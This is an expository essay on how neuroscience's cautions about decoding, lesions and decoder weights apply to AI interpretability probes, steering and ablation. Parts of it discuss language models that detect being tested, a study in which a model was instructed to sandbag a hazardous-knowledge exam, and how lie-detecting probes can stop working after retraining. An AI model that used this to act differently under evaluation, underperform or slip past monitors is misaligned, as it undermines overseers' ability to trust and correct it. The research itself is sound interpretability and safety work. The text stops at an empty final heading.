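# Neuroscience's warnings about inferring what neurons and directions do, and their place in AI interpretability

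## Kinds of claim about neurons and directions, and the evidence for each

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into outputs. An automatic training process adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until the outputs are good, and researchers have to work out afterwards what those numbers do. They often claim that a particular neuron, or a pattern of activity across many neurons, represents truth or controls whether the network refuses a request. Neuroscientists have made similar claims about brains for much longer, and they have documented how the evidence misleads. An experimenter can read information out of a brain area even if the rest of the brain doesn't use the information in that area, and the effects of damage to an area can give a false picture of what it did.

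Safety researchers worry that language models, the networks behind chatbots, may behave differently when a prompt looks like an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models with public weights and reported that each contains a direction separating test prompts from ordinary ones. In several of the models, pushing the activity along that direction also made the output mention being tested more often. Whether this shows that the models represent being tested depends on what "represent" means, since some meanings require much more evidence than others.

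### Units, activations and directions

A network consists of layers of many units, the artificial counterparts of neurons. A unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The result for a given input is the unit's activation. The activations of a layer with 4,000 units form a vector, or a point in a space with 4,000 axes. A direction is a vector in that space that combines the units in fixed proportions, and along which a variable supposedly rises and falls. In language models, researchers usually read a vector that is a running total to which every layer adds its output. There is one such vector for each token (a word or piece of a word).

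Heidari and colleagues built their direction from 16 pairs of prompts. Within a pair the task stays the same and only the framing changes, for instance from "You are talking to a real user:" to "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". Write $a(x)$ for the activation vector at some layer on the last token of prompt $x$, $x_i^+$ for the ordinary version of pair $i$ and $x_i^-$ for the test version. The direction is the average difference,

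$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a(x_i^+) - a(x_i^-)\right),$$

which they then scale to length one and call $\hat v$. A new prompt gets the score $a(x)\cdot\hat v$, that is, the two vectors multiplied coordinate by coordinate and summed. High scores lie towards ordinary use and low scores towards tests. This is about the simplest possible decoder, the neuroscientist's word for a model that predicts a chosen variable from neural activity. People who study artificial networks call the same thing a probe.

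Early interpretability researchers looked at individual units rather than mixtures of them. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace this habit to the "neuron doctrine", the view that the single neuron is the functional unit of the nervous system. The doctrine ran into trouble in both brains and networks because many single neurons respond to several unrelated things. The favoured explanation for networks is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. This works as long as only a few features are active at a time. "Feature" has no agreed formal definition. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use it for any meaningful, interpretable representation, from an edge detector to the concept "Golden Gate Bridge", and that loose sense is enough here.

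If superposition is right, listing a network's units doesn't list its features, so researchers train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find them. It has two layers. The first turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The second multiplies each non-zero number by its own direction and adds up the results to rebuild the original vector. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and few non-zero numbers. A person or another model then looks at the inputs that activate a direction and labels it. The rebuilding is far from perfect. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million learned features, its text prediction fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

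### Four claims of rising strength

Someone who says a direction "represents being tested" may mean only that this variable can be decoded from the network's activity. They may also mean that the network uses this information, that the direction has a particular causal role, or that it belongs to a mechanism they can describe.

A variable is decodable if some decoder of a stated kind can predict it from activity that was not used to fit the decoder. Neuroscientists fit the decoder to recordings from an animal's neurons or to scans of a person's brain, and interpretability researchers fit a probe to stored activations. A decoder's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because the information may be present in a form that the decoder cannot use. For the test direction, the evidence is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ordinary prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen test prompt.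 Guessing gives 0.5, and Heidari and colleagues found values above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models.

So something is decodable, but showing that it is "being tested" takes more work. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions against chat messages, and then rewrote ordinary chat messages as multiple-choice or structured word problems. The probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. When she trained a second probe on data in which format no longer predicted the label, the figure fell to 7.2%, although this probe's training data included every kind of prompt it was later tested on, which makes its success less impressive. She used only one model. The matched pairs of Heidari and colleagues offer some protection, because format hardly varies within a pair. But their scoring prompts came from real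 chat logs and an honesty benchmark, which they acknowledge differ in topic, style and length. Their direction did better than a random one, but that comparison doesn't show whether it detects tests or test-like formatting.

A direction can also depend on the wording of the prompts used to build it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built 36 directions in each of ten small models by crossing six ways of announcing a test with six ways of announcing ordinary use, always around identical task text. Similarity between directions is usually measured by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. Two directions built with the same wording and different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, but with different wordings it was about 0.37. Noël presents this as a fault in the method of estimation and draws no conclusion about whether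 models represent being tested. Anyone reporting such a direction therefore needs to name the wording used to build it.

Information is used if changing it, with everything else held fixed, would change later computation or behaviour. Evidence of use has to come from intervening on the system. Neuroscientists damage a part permanently (a lesion), silence it temporarily (inactivation) or stimulate it. In artificial networks, the counterpart of lesions and inactivation is ablation, which replaces a component's activation with zero, with an average, or with its value on another input. Steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the network runs, corresponds to stimulation. Activation patching has no close equivalent in brains. The experimenter copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measures the change in output. If copying an activation from "the capital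 of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, the activation carried something that differs between the two prompts, such as the country. The experiment does not test for information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

Heidari and colleagues tried steering on four of their models and had another language model grade, from 0 to 3, how much awareness of a test each output showed. Without steering, at least 93.9% of outputs in every model scored 0, and the grades barely correlated with the probe's scores across prompts, though a correlation would be hard to detect with so few non-zero grades. Steering towards the test side raised the average grade by about 1.5 in one model and by 0.7 and 0.2 in two others. The fourth gave irregular results and many empty outputs. The direction therefore appears to affect how much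 test awareness the outputs show in at least three models. However, they scaled the added vector so that at full strength it was as long as a typical activation vector, and the much smaller differences that arise on real prompts may not have this effect.

An earlier study got nearly the opposite result with a different behaviour. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to underperform on an exam about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%, and then tried to restore the lost accuracy. Steering along their probe directions restored less than 5% of it, even though the best probes separated test from deployment text well (AUROC up to 0.829). Adding a sentence to the prompt to suggest real deployment restored 83% of it. "Used" therefore always means "used for some behaviour", and a variable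 can be decodable from a direction without affecting that behaviour through that direction.

Truth directions, along which true statements supposedly separate from false ones, show the same gap. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a general direction that classified statements with at least 85% accuracy in every domain they tried, from logic to insider trading. Steering a smaller model had only tiny effects. A general direction of this type weakened the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while most directions specific to one domain strengthened it. One explanation they suggest is that the general direction blends narrower ones, and that only those influence the output.

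A causal role is the operation that a part performs, and many different roles can produce the same change in output. When Nguyen and colleagues steered learned features, one labelled for Japanese emoticons recovered about 21% of the lost accuracy, while the best feature recovered 25%. This does not establish that the emoticon feature handles the decision to underperform. The role of the test direction is uncertain for the same reason. It may carry something like a verdict, "this is a test", to later layers that use it, or it may only make words such as "evaluation" more likely. Steering would raise the grades in either case, because the grader reads only the text. But steering should change behaviour in which tests go unmentioned, such as honesty or refusal, only if the direction carries a verdict.

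To test a causal role, researchers therefore first state the operation they think is being performed and make a prediction that rival operations would not share. A neuroscientist might silence an area during only one stage of a task, or stimulate it and predict which choice will change. In a network, researchers usually use patching and write down the expected new output in advance.

The most demanding claim is that the part belongs to a described mechanism, in which specific parts with specific roles and connections turn the input into the behaviour. Olah compares this aim to reverse engineering a compiled computer program in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. Neuroscientists test such claims by combining maps of the wiring with recordings and interference at several connected sites. In artificial networks, researchers follow the weights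 from part to part and patch individual connections to check that each has the effect described.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives such a description for truth in a one-layer network. Each training text contains two subject-attribute pairs that are either both correct or both random, so a reader who notices that the first is false should be less sure about the second. In the trained network, a false first pair leaves large values for two different subjects, the one in the text and the one the attribute really belongs to. A normalisation step, which rescales the vector, then adjusts the confidence in the second attribute according to whether the first pair was true. Every step can be checked against the weights. However, the network is tiny compared with a chatbot, and Heidari and colleagues neither offer nor claim a comparable description for the direction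 they found.

### Access to networks and to brains

The definition of "used" includes the condition "with everything else held fixed", which is easy to meet in an artificial network. An experimenter can run the network twice on the same input and change one number anywhere inside the second run. If the random choices are the same in both runs, any difference in the output is due to that change, apart from small rounding differences between machines. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, a note by Olah, adds that researchers can record every unit's response to as many stimuli as they like, often millions. Researchers can also read the connection weights.

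Neuroscientists can do none of this with a brain. Its response to the same stimulus varies from one presentation to the next, so experimenters average over many trials, during which the animal grows tired or learns something. Electrodes and scanners capture only a small part of the activity or blur it. The brain also changes after an experimenter intervenes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which draws distinctions close to the four above, cites work on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a song area disrupted singing at once, while permanent damage to it caused a deficit from which the birds recovered. A network with fixed weights cannot relearn a skill over the following weeks, although its later parts may partly compensate for a missing component within a single run.

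Better access makes experiments easier, but it may not help as much with explanation. Biologists have mapped all the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans*, and He and colleagues note that the map was not enough to describe how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. The map lacks the strengths of the connections, which an artificial network's weights supply. But standard neuroscience methods also revealed little about how a microprocessor works, even though the experimenters could measure everything in it.

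## Information that can be decoded and information that is used

A network with two hidden units is enough to separate decodable information from used information. Both units copy the input, and only the first feeds the output:

$$h_1 = x,\qquad h_2 = x,\qquad y = h_1.$$

A probe on $h_2$ predicts $x$ perfectly, even on new inputs. Because $y$ equals $x$, $h_2$ also predicts the network's output perfectly. But nothing connects $h_2$ to the output, so an experimenter can set it to any value without changing $y$. More data or a better probe would not reveal that $h_2$ is unused, since the two units have the same value on every input. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change one of them or trace the connections.

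The network uses $x$, but not the copy in $h_2$. So anyone making a claim about use has to specify which copy of the information they mean.

### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists can seldom trace the connections between neurons, and many of them have taken decoding as evidence of representation. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) use the name "decoder's dictum" for the claim that if a decoder can extract information from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. They find the dictum, stated or implied, in experiments and reviews by some of the people who developed the decoding methods. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. Under the dictum, then, being able to decode information is strong evidence for something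 close to the system using it.

In a typical experiment, volunteers look at striped patterns tilted one way or the other while an fMRI scanner tracks blood flow in the brain, a stand-in for neural activity. The scanner produces one number for each voxel, a small block of tissue. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and the researchers check whether the sum predicts the tilt on trials that they left out of the fitting. Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning from a successful result to a representation as follows:

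1. If a decoder can tell two conditions apart, the activity contains information about which one occurred.
2. If a population of neurons represents something, some decoder must be able to recover it, since otherwise the rest of the brain could not recover it either.
3. A representation is a state that carries information about whatever reliably causes it, in a format that the system can use.
4. Linear classifiers resemble the brain's own way of reading its signals, because a single downstream neuron could compute a weighted sum.
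5. So if a linear classifier can decode the information, the brain can probably read it too, and the pattern probably represents it.

The premise about populations goes from representation to decodability, so it doesn't support an inference from decodability to representation. The argument therefore depends mostly on the resemblance between linear classifiers and the brain, which is the part Ritchie and colleagues attack. Neuroscientists already distrust nonlinear decoders as too powerful. Linear decoders are simple enough for a neuron to implement, but they are also "informationally greedy" because they use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. On their view, the dictum is false because a classifier's success doesn't show which difference it found.

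Their best example is the primary visual cortex (V1), where researchers already know a good deal about the code. Many V1 neurons respond to lines of a particular orientation, and neurons with the same preference sit together in columns. Classifiers decode orientation from V1 very well, even though voxels are too coarse to resolve the columns. Each voxel may happen to contain slightly more of one kind of column, or the classifier may pick up a large-scale bias in V1's map of the visual field, or a response to the edges of the picture. The last two would have little to do with how V1 encodes orientation. So even where an area does represent the decoded variable, the decoder may be using a different signal.

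Decoding can also rank brain areas wrongly. Ritchie and colleagues cite a study by Seymour and colleagues in which a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Most neurons in V5/MT+ encode direction, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. Decoding can also fail when the information is present. Dubois and colleagues could not decode the identity of a face from fMRI in monkeys' anterior face patches, though single-neuron recordings show that cells there distinguish faces.

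### Adding behaviour, and then intervening

Ritchie and colleagues would keep decoding but support the inference with a psychological model of how people use the information. Such a model might place each picture at a point in a space, with similar pictures close together, and predict that people hesitate over pictures near the boundary between two categories. The researcher then measures the same distances in brain activity. Carlson and Ritchie did this and found that people categorised a picture faster when its activity pattern lay further from the classifier's boundary. Such a match suggests that the activity has a format suited to the behaviour, although Ritchie and colleagues say these results do not yet establish what the brain represents.

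Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson ran this type of test across the brain in *Finding Decodable Information That Can Be Read Out in Behaviour* (2018). They moved a small window through fMRI data, trained a classifier on object category at each position, and checked whether the classifier also predicted how people categorised the pictures. They could decode category throughout the visual brain, but only some of the decodable patterns predicted behaviour. The link was strongest in the anterior ventral temporal cortex, a late stage of object processing. An earlier experiment by Williams and colleagues, described by Ritchie and colleagues, had a similar result. Shape was decodable from both early visual cortex and the lateral occipital cortex, but only the lateral occipital cortex showed better decoding on trials that participants got right.

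These tests rule out some candidates, but an area can pass them without being used. In the two-unit network, distances in $h_2$ predict the output exactly as well as distances in $h_1$. Ritchie and colleagues similarly note that a raw correlation with behaviour may arise because an area carries information that correlates with the information used elsewhere. Their solution addresses information in an unsuitable format, but not a copy in a suitable format that no other area uses.

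Testing whether the brain uses information requires an intervention. *Dissociated Functional Significance of Decision-Related Activity in the Primate Dorsal Stream* (Katz, Yates, Pillow and Huk, 2016) reports such an experiment. Monkeys judged the direction of moving dots while the researchers recorded from two brain areas. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) fired in a pattern that looked like a running tally of the evidence, and their activity correlated strongly with the animal's choice. Activity in the middle temporal area (MT) correlated only weakly with choice. The researchers then silenced each area with a drug. Silencing MT severely impaired the judgements, whereas silencing LIP had no measurable effect on them. The LIP injections did alter the monkeys' eye movements in a separate free-choice task, which indicates that the drug was active. Ranking the areas by how well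 their activity predicted the decision would therefore have wrongly suggested that LIP mattered more to the judgements than MT.

Another area may have taken over, so the lack of an effect does not show that the silenced area was unused. A small change to the two-unit network shows how this could happen. Let the output be the larger of the two copies of $x$, $y = \max(h_1, h_2)$, with $x$ never negative. Setting either unit to zero leaves $y$ unchanged, but $y$ still depends on both units, because raising either one above $x$ raises $y$.

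Katz and colleagues noted that the lack of effect in LIP was stable over trials and sessions. This counts against gradual relearning, but another area taking over at once would have produced the same stability. In 2022 Jeurissen and colleagues silenced LIP in one hemisphere in each of four monkeys and found that decisions became biased. The bias then faded, both within a session and across sessions, while the neurons stayed silent, and they concluded that unaffected areas had compensated. So the earlier LIP result is weaker evidence that the brain doesn't use LIP for these decisions than it first seemed. The MT result still shows that neurons whose activity correlates weakly with choice can have a large causal effect on it.

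### Receivers, and decoding from the retina

de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, trace much of the trouble to the word "information". In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, a transmitter sends a signal over a channel to a receiver, which has to decode it. Take a thermostat with a wire to a heater. In one design the heater runs for as long as current flows, and in another each pulse switches it on or off. The same current then means different things, and a measurement of the current alone doesn't settle which. An encrypted message is likewise noise to anyone without the key. When researchers decode a brain scan they are the receivers, but what they usually want to know is what other parts of the brain receive.

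The rest of the brain may be unable to use information that an experimenter can decode from V1. A classifier that decodes orientation often combines signals from the whole of V1. A neuron in V2, the next area along, gets input from only a small region of V1, so there may be no V2 neuron that could compute the classifier's sum. Maps in the visual cortex are a clearer example. Neighbouring points on the retina correspond to neighbouring points in V1, so an experimenter can tell from a scan where an object was. But it is hard to see how the rest of the brain could learn that two V1 neurons are physically close together. DF, a patient with brain damage, has a recoverable map in V1 but is severely impaired at judging where objects lie relative to one another.

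In the two-unit network, the experimenter is the only receiver of $h_2$. de-Wit and colleagues recommend choosing a specific receiver and finding which aspect of the activity affects it. They single out an experiment by van Kerkoerle and colleagues, who recorded from V1 and a later area, V4, at the same time. Signals from V1 to V4 used a higher frequency range than signals from V4 to V1. When the researchers induced higher-frequency activity in V1, activity in V4 increased, and lower-frequency activity in V4 had the corresponding effect on V1.

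A decoder with no limits on its complexity makes matters worse. Suppose a variable $Y$, such as the identity of an object, affects an early stage of processing $A$, and a later stage $B$ learns about $Y$ only through $A$. The data processing inequality then gives

$$I(Y;B)\le I(Y;A),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The reason is simple. Anyone with a decoder for $B$ can put the processing that leads from $A$ to $B$ in front of it, and the combination is a decoder for $A$ that does just as well. So if the identity of an object is decodable from late visual cortex, a sufficiently powerful decoder could also get it from the retina, although the retina does not recognise objects. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, report that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding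 from the retina".

The argument holds only if $B$ has no other source of information about $Y$. Feedback in the brain can break that condition. Ritchie and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers decoded the shape of objects in peripheral vision from the part of V1 that handles central vision, presumably because later areas had sent the information back. In a language model, the inequality holds for all the token vectors of a layer taken together, but not for a single token's vector, because later layers can add information from other tokens to it.

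By the retina argument, an unrestricted probe can't show where a network computes something. With a restricted probe, accuracy can rise from layer to layer, since processing may put the same information into a form the probe can decode. The result then depends on how the researcher restricts the probe.

### Control tasks and irrelevant properties

Interpretability researchers came to this problem by studying language models. By 2019 they had trained probes to recover parts of speech and sentence structure from these models, often with very high accuracy. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examined how much of that success came from the probe's own learning. It used ELMo, a 2018 language model, and probes that assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech.

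For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Probe selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a probe selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a probe selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the larger one could have memorised nearly everything. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised probe selectivity to 16.6, with accuracy on parts of speech at 97.2%.

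Measuring selectivity also changed which of two ELMo layers looked better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially on a model with random weights, so it depends on the activations and not only on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how compactly the labels can be described with the help of the activations, which removes the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

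Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to probes that predict success or failure from a model's internal states during step-by-step reasoning. Such a probe could score well by detecting only how far along the reasoning a state came from, so the control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so they pick up more than position.

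None of this is evidence that the model uses the information. Control tasks were designed to test whether the information comes from the activations or from the probe, so probes on $h_1$ and $h_2$ have exactly the same selectivity.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) looked for properties that could be decoded from a network even though it didn't need them. Their networks read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could never help with the decision. The researchers then probed for tense using sentences in both tenses. For one network trained on this data, the probe's accuracy was 82.79%, compared with 82.93% for the same kind of network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Guessing gives 50%.

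Much of that information came from the word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to 63.07% with past-tense data and 63.75% with ordinary data. Accuracy was still above chance, and still almost the same whether or not tense could help.

They also built an artificial task to rule out interference from natural language. The network received two strings of the letters a and b and had to classify whether they began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it considerably better than chance. The probe did worse on smaller networks, which suggests that networks with less capacity keep less irrelevant information.

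The experiment shows that information can be decodable without being needed for the task. It doesn't show that the information has no effect. Ravichander and colleagues did not alter the information inside the network to see whether the answer changed, so a stray "c" might still have affected some outputs.

### Removing the information

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) intervened on BERT, a language model from 2018. They removed information about a property, such as part of speech, from the model's final activation vectors and measured how well it could still predict words. They reasoned that if the model predicted worse without this information, it had been using it.

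To remove a property they first train a linear probe to predict it. For a probe with a single direction $\hat w$ of length one, they replace each activation vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w,$$

which leaves the vector unchanged except that it no longer varies along $\hat w$. With many labels the probe has several directions, and they remove all of them. A new probe may still find the property in what remains, so they train another, remove its directions too, and continue until no linear probe does more than one percentage point better than always guessing the commonest label. The method is called iterative nullspace projection.

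Removing directions from a vector damages it, whatever those directions encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions. BERT's word prediction was about 94% accurate before any directions were removed.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
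| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The clearest evidence of use is for coarse parts of speech. Removing information about them lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 5. A probe could also easily find phrase boundaries, but removing that information did not reduce accuracy. This result applies only to the layer tested, and Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may have used phrase boundaries at an earlier one.

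The damage from removing grammatical relations is much weaker evidence that BERT uses them. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing as many at random accounts for nearly 82 of the 87 points lost. In a second experiment, which hid the word to be predicted from BERT, as training does, random removal did exactly as much harm as removing grammatical relations. Elazar and colleagues also supplied the removed property as an extra input and retrained the output layer. This restored word prediction fully for four of the other five properties and almost fully for fine parts of speech (92.7%), but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the procedure had destroyed other information along with them.

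Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage from removing it ($p = 0.871$). With only six properties, they could have missed all but a very strong correlation. Raw probe accuracy is also hard to compare across properties, because always guessing the most common label is right 86% of the time for named entities and 11% for grammatical relations. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence than this correlation that decodable information can go unused.

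As a shortcut, many researchers remove only the one direction their probe found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested what this does in small networks that track a running state, such as how many brackets are open or whether the number of ones so far is odd. After removing the direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. In nearly every case it recovered the original accuracy, because the information was still there in other directions.

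Suppose the probe in the two-unit network reads $h_1$, and the experimenter sets $h_1$ to zero. The output collapses, which shows that it depends on the copy of $x$ in $h_1$, but a new probe can still read $x$ from $h_2$. If the original probe reads $h_2$ instead, removing $h_2$ has no effect on the output, even though the output depends entirely on $x$. Neither experiment tests what the network would do without $x$, because each leaves one copy of $x$ in place.

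The conclusions changed when Jiang removed directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had. On two tasks, removing a single direction had lowered the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%, which would normally count as evidence that they didn't use the information. Removing the whole set of directions eliminated between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine out of ten combinations of task and network, while removing random sets of the same size eliminated at most 4%. On bracket tracking, however, the procedure removed most of the layer without finishing, and random removal also did serious damage.

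Jiang's networks were small, and results varied a good deal between training runs. In one run, the network still solved the task after Jiang removed 23 directions, even though a new linear probe then did barely better than guessing. The information may have survived in a nonlinear form that the probe could not read. Jiang also found that the layer where a probe works best isn't necessarily the one where removal hurts most. In a language model with 160 million parameters that Jiang adapted to bracket tracking, the probe did best at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most harm at layer 7.

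### Thoughts that leave the answer unchanged

Decoding becomes more tempting when a model reasons without words. Most language models work through a hard problem by writing out the steps. Latent reasoning models such as Coconut and CODI instead feed an internal vector back in as the next input several times before they answer, and nobody can read these vectors directly. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that the vectors hold recognisable steps. When researchers translated them into words for correctly solved maths problems, the result of an intermediate step could appear among the five top-ranked words.

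Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, asked whether such patterns depend on the latent reasoning. They trained Coconut, CODI and several comparison models from GPT-2 small (2019). On a task that required following a chain of links through a graph, Coconut's developers had found that its thoughts first spread probability over several possible next steps and then concentrated it on those leading to the target. They took this as a sign that the model was searching several paths at once. Aswal and colleagues reproduced the pattern, but they also found it in a control trained with the same curriculum. The control had fixed, learned tokens in place of Coconut's thoughts, so it could not feed a vector back. On arithmetic, the same control yielded correct intermediate results more often than CODI did.

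They also removed the thoughts and let the models answer immediately. This barely changed accuracy on the graph task, where Coconut went from 98.0% to 97.8% and CODI stayed at 80.0%. Accuracy on arithmetic fell sharply, from 35.7% to 7.7% for Coconut and from 41.8% to 25.6% for CODI. However, one variant of Coconut, trained on a less orderly curriculum, did better at arithmetic without its thoughts (39.1%) than with them (30.8%).

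The graph result is open to the same objection as the LIP result, because other parts of the model may have taken over once the thoughts were removed. To address this, Aswal and colleagues used activation patching, which leaves the thoughts in place. They ran the model on a problem with a different answer and copied in activations from the original run to see which ones restored the original output. On the graph task, activations from the thoughts restored almost nothing, while those from the prompt restored a lot. This makes it less likely that other parts of the model had compensated for the missing thoughts. On arithmetic, copying all the thoughts together had a strong effect in both Coconut and CODI.

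Even the arithmetic finding does not show that the decoded steps produce the answer. Removing or copying a thought changes everything in it, not only the intermediate value that can be decoded. To show that this value helps produce the answer, a researcher would have to change it alone, say from 12 to 15, and check that the answer changes as the arithmetic requires.

### What a probe can still do

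Ivanova and colleagues argue that researchers should design a probe for the question they want to answer, and they set out the requirements for different questions.

They see no reason to limit the probe's complexity if the aim is only to find out whether a variable can be predicted from the activity, as long as nobody concludes that the variable is used. To compare two descriptions of what drives a layer, they recommend an encoder, a model that predicts the activity from the variables, because two sets of variables may be equally decodable while one explains far more of the activity. Experimenters can also use a probe to decide where to intervene, as in amnesic probing, and here too the theory sets no limit on the probe's complexity. If the question is about the structure of a representation, the form of the probe is the hypothesis, and a simpler form makes the finding more interesting.

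The remaining aim is to test usability, meaning whether later parts of the system could easily extract the variable. For this they recommend a decoder that imitates those later parts. Many neuroscientists choose a linear decoder for that reason, and this is the best defence of the premise that Ritchie and colleagues attack. That defence has some force for artificial networks, where each unit begins by computing a weighted sum of its inputs. If a linear probe succeeds, a single unit in the next layer could in principle compute the same thing.

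A linear probe imitates a real receiver imperfectly. Ivanova and colleagues note that much computation within neurons is nonlinear, as are most of the steps between layers of a language model, so a linear probe may miss information that the system can easily use. Jiang's run with 23 directions may be an example. A probe may also find information that the system can't use if it has access to more than any real receiver does, as with a classifier that reads the whole of V1. Even a perfect imitation would show only that the information is usable. The copy in $h_2$ is fully usable, but whether later layers use it depends on the network's weights, which are not used to fit the probe.

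Other uses of probes don't require the network to use the information. de-Wit and colleagues give the examples of detecting lies and finding out whether a coma patient is conscious, where the experimenter is the intended receiver. A developer who wants an alarm to go off when a language model lies is in the same position. In the two-unit network, a monitor on $h_2$ would report $x$ without error. The general truth direction of Ying and colleagues comes close to a real example of this. It classified statements well in every domain, but steering a model along it had very little effect.

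But "reliable prediction" is hard to achieve. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 statements are lies and that a probe is right 85% of the time on both lies and true statements. It will flag eight or nine of the lies, along with about 1,500 true statements. Accuracy may also fall sharply on inputs unlike those used to build the probe, as Devbunova found with reformatted chat messages. A monitoring probe therefore needs testing on the kinds of input it will be used on, including cases where the obvious cues are misleading.

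Causal use may still matter in practice, because further training is more likely to preserve information that the network's performance depends on. The output does not depend on $h_2$, so training could turn $h_2$ into noise, and the monitor would stop working while the network behaved exactly as before. Even when the network does use the monitored copy of some information, training could shift its reliance to a redundant copy. A developer who relies on such a probe would need to test it again whenever the model changes.

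## Why a decoder's weights do not show where a signal lies

A linear decoder can give a large weight to a channel (a single voxel or electrode) that contains no signal, because its weights have to cancel noise as well as pick up the signal. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that this can happen even when the decoder is perfect. Neuroscientists can therefore be wrong when they assume, as they often do, that the voxels or electrodes with the largest weights are the ones most strongly related to the experimental condition. Interpretability researchers make a similar assumption when they treat a probe's weight vector as the direction along which a network represents a variable.

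### The two-channel case

Let $s$ be the signal an experimenter wants to recover and $n$ a disturbance such as the heartbeat. They are independent, with mean zero and variance one. One channel picks up both and the other picks up only the disturbance:

$$x_1 = s + n,\qquad x_2 = n.$$

Subtracting the second channel from the first gives $s$ exactly, so the best decoder has weights $(1,-1)$. The weights are equally large, but $x_2$ is uncorrelated with $s$ and would be useless for predicting it on its own. An experimenter who finds two non-zero weights can conclude only that at least one of the channels contains the signal.

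To find out which, multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the channels. This matrix has the variance of each channel on its diagonal (here 2 and 1) and the covariance between them elsewhere (here 1):

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Haufe and colleagues call the result the activation pattern. It correctly places the signal in the first channel and not in the second.

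The channel without the signal can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, two conditions differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated, and the optimal classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The classifier's output correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

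### The general formula

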